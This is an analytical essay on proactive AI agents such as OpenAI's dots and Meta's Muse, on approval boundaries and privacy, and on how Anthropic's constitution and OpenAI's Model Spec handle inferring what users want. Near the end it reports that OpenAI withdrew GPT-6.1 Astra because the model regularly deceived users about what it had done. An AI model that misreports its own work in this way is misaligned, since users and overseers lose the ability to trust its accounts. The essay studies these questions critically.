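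A dot, OpenAI's always-on assistant, has less freedom than a chief of staff, who decides many things without asking. The user gives it a goal and sets boundaries on what it can do by itself (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). The user also chooses which of more than 4,000 apps to connect. When the user isn't using it, the dot looks through those apps for ways to help, with tools that can read but not change anything. OpenAI calls this "proactive research" (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). The dot can also run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). It asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

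OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced the wider release on 2 December, describes someone who bought a television a few weeks ago. Her dot notices that the same model is now \$300 cheaper and looks up the shop's price-matching policy. It starts a refund request only after she approves. The first two steps only involve reading, but the request goes to the shop in her name, so it needs her permission.

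Nearly everyone would want that refund. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. The log is a less reliable guide to what people want in this case, because two volunteers may already have agreed by phone to swap. Changing the shifts would also affect people who never gave the dot any instructions. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell draws a similar line between letting AI find a better deal on her internet bill and letting it sign her up with a new provider.

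Asking for approval every time loses a little value when the dot is right. With the values from the tax form example, if there is a 95% chance that the woman wants the form filled in, doing it unasked is worth 3.5 on average and asking first is worth 2.8, so an assistant that always asks gives up 0.7 each time. But if the assistant's estimate is too high and the real chance is 70%, asking first is better by 0.8. Always asking is therefore a sensible precaution when nobody has checked the assistant's probabilities.

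OpenAI lets users set standing preferences through "Custom Rules". Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. A good rule would cover an easily recognised kind of action, such as "you may request refunds but never accept store credit". A rule such as "only bother me with important things" would leave the dot to decide what is important, which is the judgement the user was trying to control.

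Read-only access prevents a dot from sending or deleting anything during its research, but the reading itself can be unwelcome. A dot that searches a mailbox for an overdue invoice may also read a friend's account of her divorce. The user permits both by connecting the mailbox, and the friend has no say. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI is also working on having dots join meetings to take notes. That would extend the same problem to everyone at the meeting.

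Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to turn dots on by default for enterprise customers on 13 January. Computer History is off by default for the same customers, although a dot can do more. After 13 January, the number of companies with dots switched on will be a poor measure of how many wanted them, because it will include companies that just left the default in place.

### Meta's Muse

Meta's Muse is a personal agent for a much wider public. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff says its defining feature is that it is always running and looking for ways to help. He gave it access to his inbox, where it found an important message he had missed and drafted a reply. He edited the draft with Muse's help before it went out.

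The user couldn't have asked for help with the missed message because he didn't know it was there. Editing the reply also let him correct any mistake about what he wanted to say.

Muse is free, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This gives Meta a financial interest in what the agent suggests. Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks while it is still under warranty. If Muse finds the warranty, she saves the price of a new machine and Meta earns nothing, but if Muse instead finds her a good offer on a new machine and she accepts it, Meta earns a fee. She might be pleased with the offer, so counting accepted suggestions would not reveal that she could have avoided the expense.

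Zuckerberg's plan doesn't show that Muse favours purchases. Outside researchers could test whether it does by giving it problems that have both free and paid solutions and counting how often it mentions the free one first. A subscription avoids the incentive to favour purchases, though a company that sells subscriptions still gains when people feel unable to cancel.

The products differ mainly in how far they go beyond recording:

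| Product | What it reads | What it does unasked | How the user limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Pictures of the screen | Stores them for later searches | Turns it on or off, excludes apps and sites |
| Chronicle (withdrawn) | Pictures of the screen | Wrote summaries for Codex | Paused it, edited or deleted summaries |
| Computer History | Clicks, typing, app switches and some window contents | Writes summaries, suggests automations | Chooses apps and sites, pauses, deletes |
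| Dots | Connected apps | Researches, prepares work, sends notices | Chooses apps, sets goals, boundaries and Custom Rules |
| Muse | Data the user shares, such as an inbox | Looks for missed messages and other ways to help | Decides what to share |

### What early reviews can show

Independent accounts support some of the companies' claims. Casey Newton of Platformer, a technology newsletter, was impressed by dots after limited testing. His dot answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy. It also helped with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. These tasks suit an agent with wide access because they mainly involve the tedious work of collecting facts that already exist.

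Newton's dot also declined a radio show invitation because it clashed with his schedule. A calendar shows that two things overlap but not which one matters more. If the other appointment was a weekly call he could easily have moved, he may have preferred the radio show. Judging which matters more is harder than finding a lease, and a mistake is less visible because the show will invite somebody else.

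Ortiz had been one of the biggest sceptics of proactive agents. She set up a dot on a whim and gave it no instructions, and it began sending her notices about things it had spotted. She writes that these "have honestly amazed me". Her praise counts for more than an enthusiast's would, but her article doesn't count the dot's false alarms or missed needs, so it could read the same whether ten out of 12 notices were excellent or ten out of 200.

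Reviewers are also unusual users because they get a great deal of email, work to deadlines and are paid to try new products. An agent that finds a message a reporter missed may have much less to find for someone who gets six emails a day, but it would still search that person's inbox.

These articles appeared within about two months of the products' release, some within hours or days. In that time a reviewer can judge whether a dot filled in a form correctly, but not whether its user is glad to have handed over such tasks. To find out, OpenAI or Meta could ask users six months later whether they would delegate the same tasks again, including things the agent declined or cancelled, which people are least likely to remember.

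Users also depend on an agent's account of what it did while they were away. OpenAI announced the day before it launched dots that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots launched with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned. Since December, dots have also had an activity view where users can watch, stop or redirect work in progress. A list that the software produces automatically would be more reliable evidence of past work than the model's own description.

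### Anthropic's constitution

Product controls determine what an assistant can see and do, but not how it should interpret what it sees. Anthropic addresses interpretation in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out the conduct it wants from its Claude models.

Anthropic asks Claude to start from what the person immediately wants and to interpret the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want Claude to change the argument.

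Claude should also consider the goal behind the request and the standards the person hasn't mentioned. In one of Anthropic's examples, a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug. She presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should tell her about other bugs it notices, but it needn't fix them. She probably also wants Claude to keep using the same programming language, although she never said so.

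This distinction between pointing something out and acting on it fits the expected-value rule well. If the programmer already knew about a second bug, she loses a few seconds reading a sentence about it, but an unrequested repair could break something she had left alone for a reason.

Respect for autonomy limits how far Claude can act on its own view of her goals. If she wants the bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can object but should then fix it her way. Claude should also give weight to her wellbeing, including in the long term. If she mentions that her boss will fire her unless the program works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to respond to it. Anthropic doesn't want this concern to become paternalistic, and it warns Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask.

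Anthropic judges a person's reliance on Claude by whether she would approve of it on reflection, a test very close to endorsed preference. If someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming, Claude can simply write it for her. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't good for her. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while helping her find other sources of it.

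Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to maximise engagement or reliance for their own sake. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

Anthropic can't determine from usage figures whether Claude meets that standard, because compulsive use and valued friendship can both lead someone to visit every evening. Telling them apart requires outside assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and a constitution is one place to write them down. Anthropic assumes, for example, that people usually know their own business and that a person's wish to learn should weigh against giving them a finished answer they request. People can read and dispute those assumptions, which is harder to do with assumptions a model has learned from clicks. But Anthropic leaves Claude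 to judge how much evidence makes an inference about someone's interests "reasonable".

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. In those versions, OpenAI tells its models to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. They should consider the context, including implicit cues and background details, and the likely interests of the people involved. These instructions don't limit context to the current message, so a model may also use what it knows from earlier conversations.

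OpenAI is stricter about goals. A model may interpret its instructions and ask about them, but it must not invent objectives or pursue a goal that neither its instructions nor the Model Spec supports. This also rules out pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. For example, a model can take into account that a user is vegetarian when she asks for a recipe, but it can't decide on its own to improve her diet.

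For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The model should stay within this scope even if it sees a good opportunity outside it. A dot's goals and boundaries are a practical form of such a scope. When an instruction is unclear, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, as Horvitz proposed in 1999.

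The two documents can help readers work out what a model would do if it followed them, and whether that would be enough. They are not evidence of how models behave. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can break a rule as basic as honesty even when its company has written it down.

### Help with one slide

Suppose a woman's activity log shows that she has worked past midnight on 14 of the last 20 weekdays. At 12:30 a.m. she opens a presentation and types, "Make this slide clearer." She doesn't mention the hour or how she feels.

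Under either set of rules, the assistant should improve the slide and keep her company's template and her figures, since she would expect that without saying so. If a total on the slide doesn't match the table on the next slide, it should tell her. It shouldn't redesign the other slides, and it has no authority to move her nine o'clock meeting or write to her manager about her workload.

The assistant can still take her late nights into account when it helps her. At 12:30 a.m., three small edits are probably more useful to her than a new layout that would take an hour to check. The assistant can choose the edits without mentioning her hours or deciding whether they are bad for her. If she wants the new layout instead, she can ask for it.

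It is harder to decide whether the assistant should mention the woman's hours. Anthropic wants Claude to care about a person's long-term wellbeing, and 14 late nights could be a sign of exhaustion. They could also mean that she looks after a child in the afternoons, has clients in Tokyo or likes working when the house is quiet. In Anthropic's own example, the programmer reveals the threat to her job herself, whereas the assistant knows about this woman's late nights only because software recorded them.

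OpenAI's rules let the assistant treat her hours as context but give it no grounds for making it a goal to get her to bed. The two approaches can lead to the same reply. The assistant could send the improved slide and offer to tidy the formatting of the remaining ones so she can finish sooner. That offer is useful whether she is exhausted or enjoying herself. Telling her "You've worked past midnight 14 times this month" would help only if certain explanations of the log are true, and might make her feel watched.

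The rules don't settle whether turning on a log for one purpose permits its use for another. A user may have enabled Computer History so that she wouldn't have to explain her projects repeatedly. OpenAI suggests pausing it or excluding apps that contain sensitive health information, but that wouldn't hide her sleeping pattern, which the assistant can infer from when she edits slides. When she turns the feature on, a product could ask a separate question such as "May I comment on your working hours?"

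They also don't specify how often a remark is appropriate. Mentioning the hour once might be kind, but if the assistant considers each conversation separately, it will have the same reasons to mention it the next night and could end up repeating the remark every late night. To avoid this, it would need to remember that it had spoken and how she responded.

A stated preference would help, but it could also conflict with a later request. Suppose that in March, at noon, she told the assistant, "Don't let me work after eleven." Tonight she asks for help with a slide. Respecting her autonomy could mean holding her to the instruction, which she gave when she was rested, or doing what she asks now, since she is an adult who knows what is due in the morning. Anthropic's reflection test seems to favour the instruction, but she might endorse an exception for an important presentation. Refusing to help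 would probably keep her up longer. Improving the slide and briefly reminding her of the instruction would partly respect both wishes, but if this happens every night, the instruction no longer has any effect.

Her employer may have preferences too. Anthropic lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict what it talks about, but not make it work against its users. A company could presumably tell an assistant to stick to work topics, in which case it wouldn't mention her hours. Asking it to encourage late work would be much closer to making it work against her. An instruction such as "help staff meet their deadlines" falls between these cases. Whoever wrote it may not have wanted anyone to lose sleep, but it gives the assistant a reason to be as useful as possible at half past midnight and no reason to suggest stopping.
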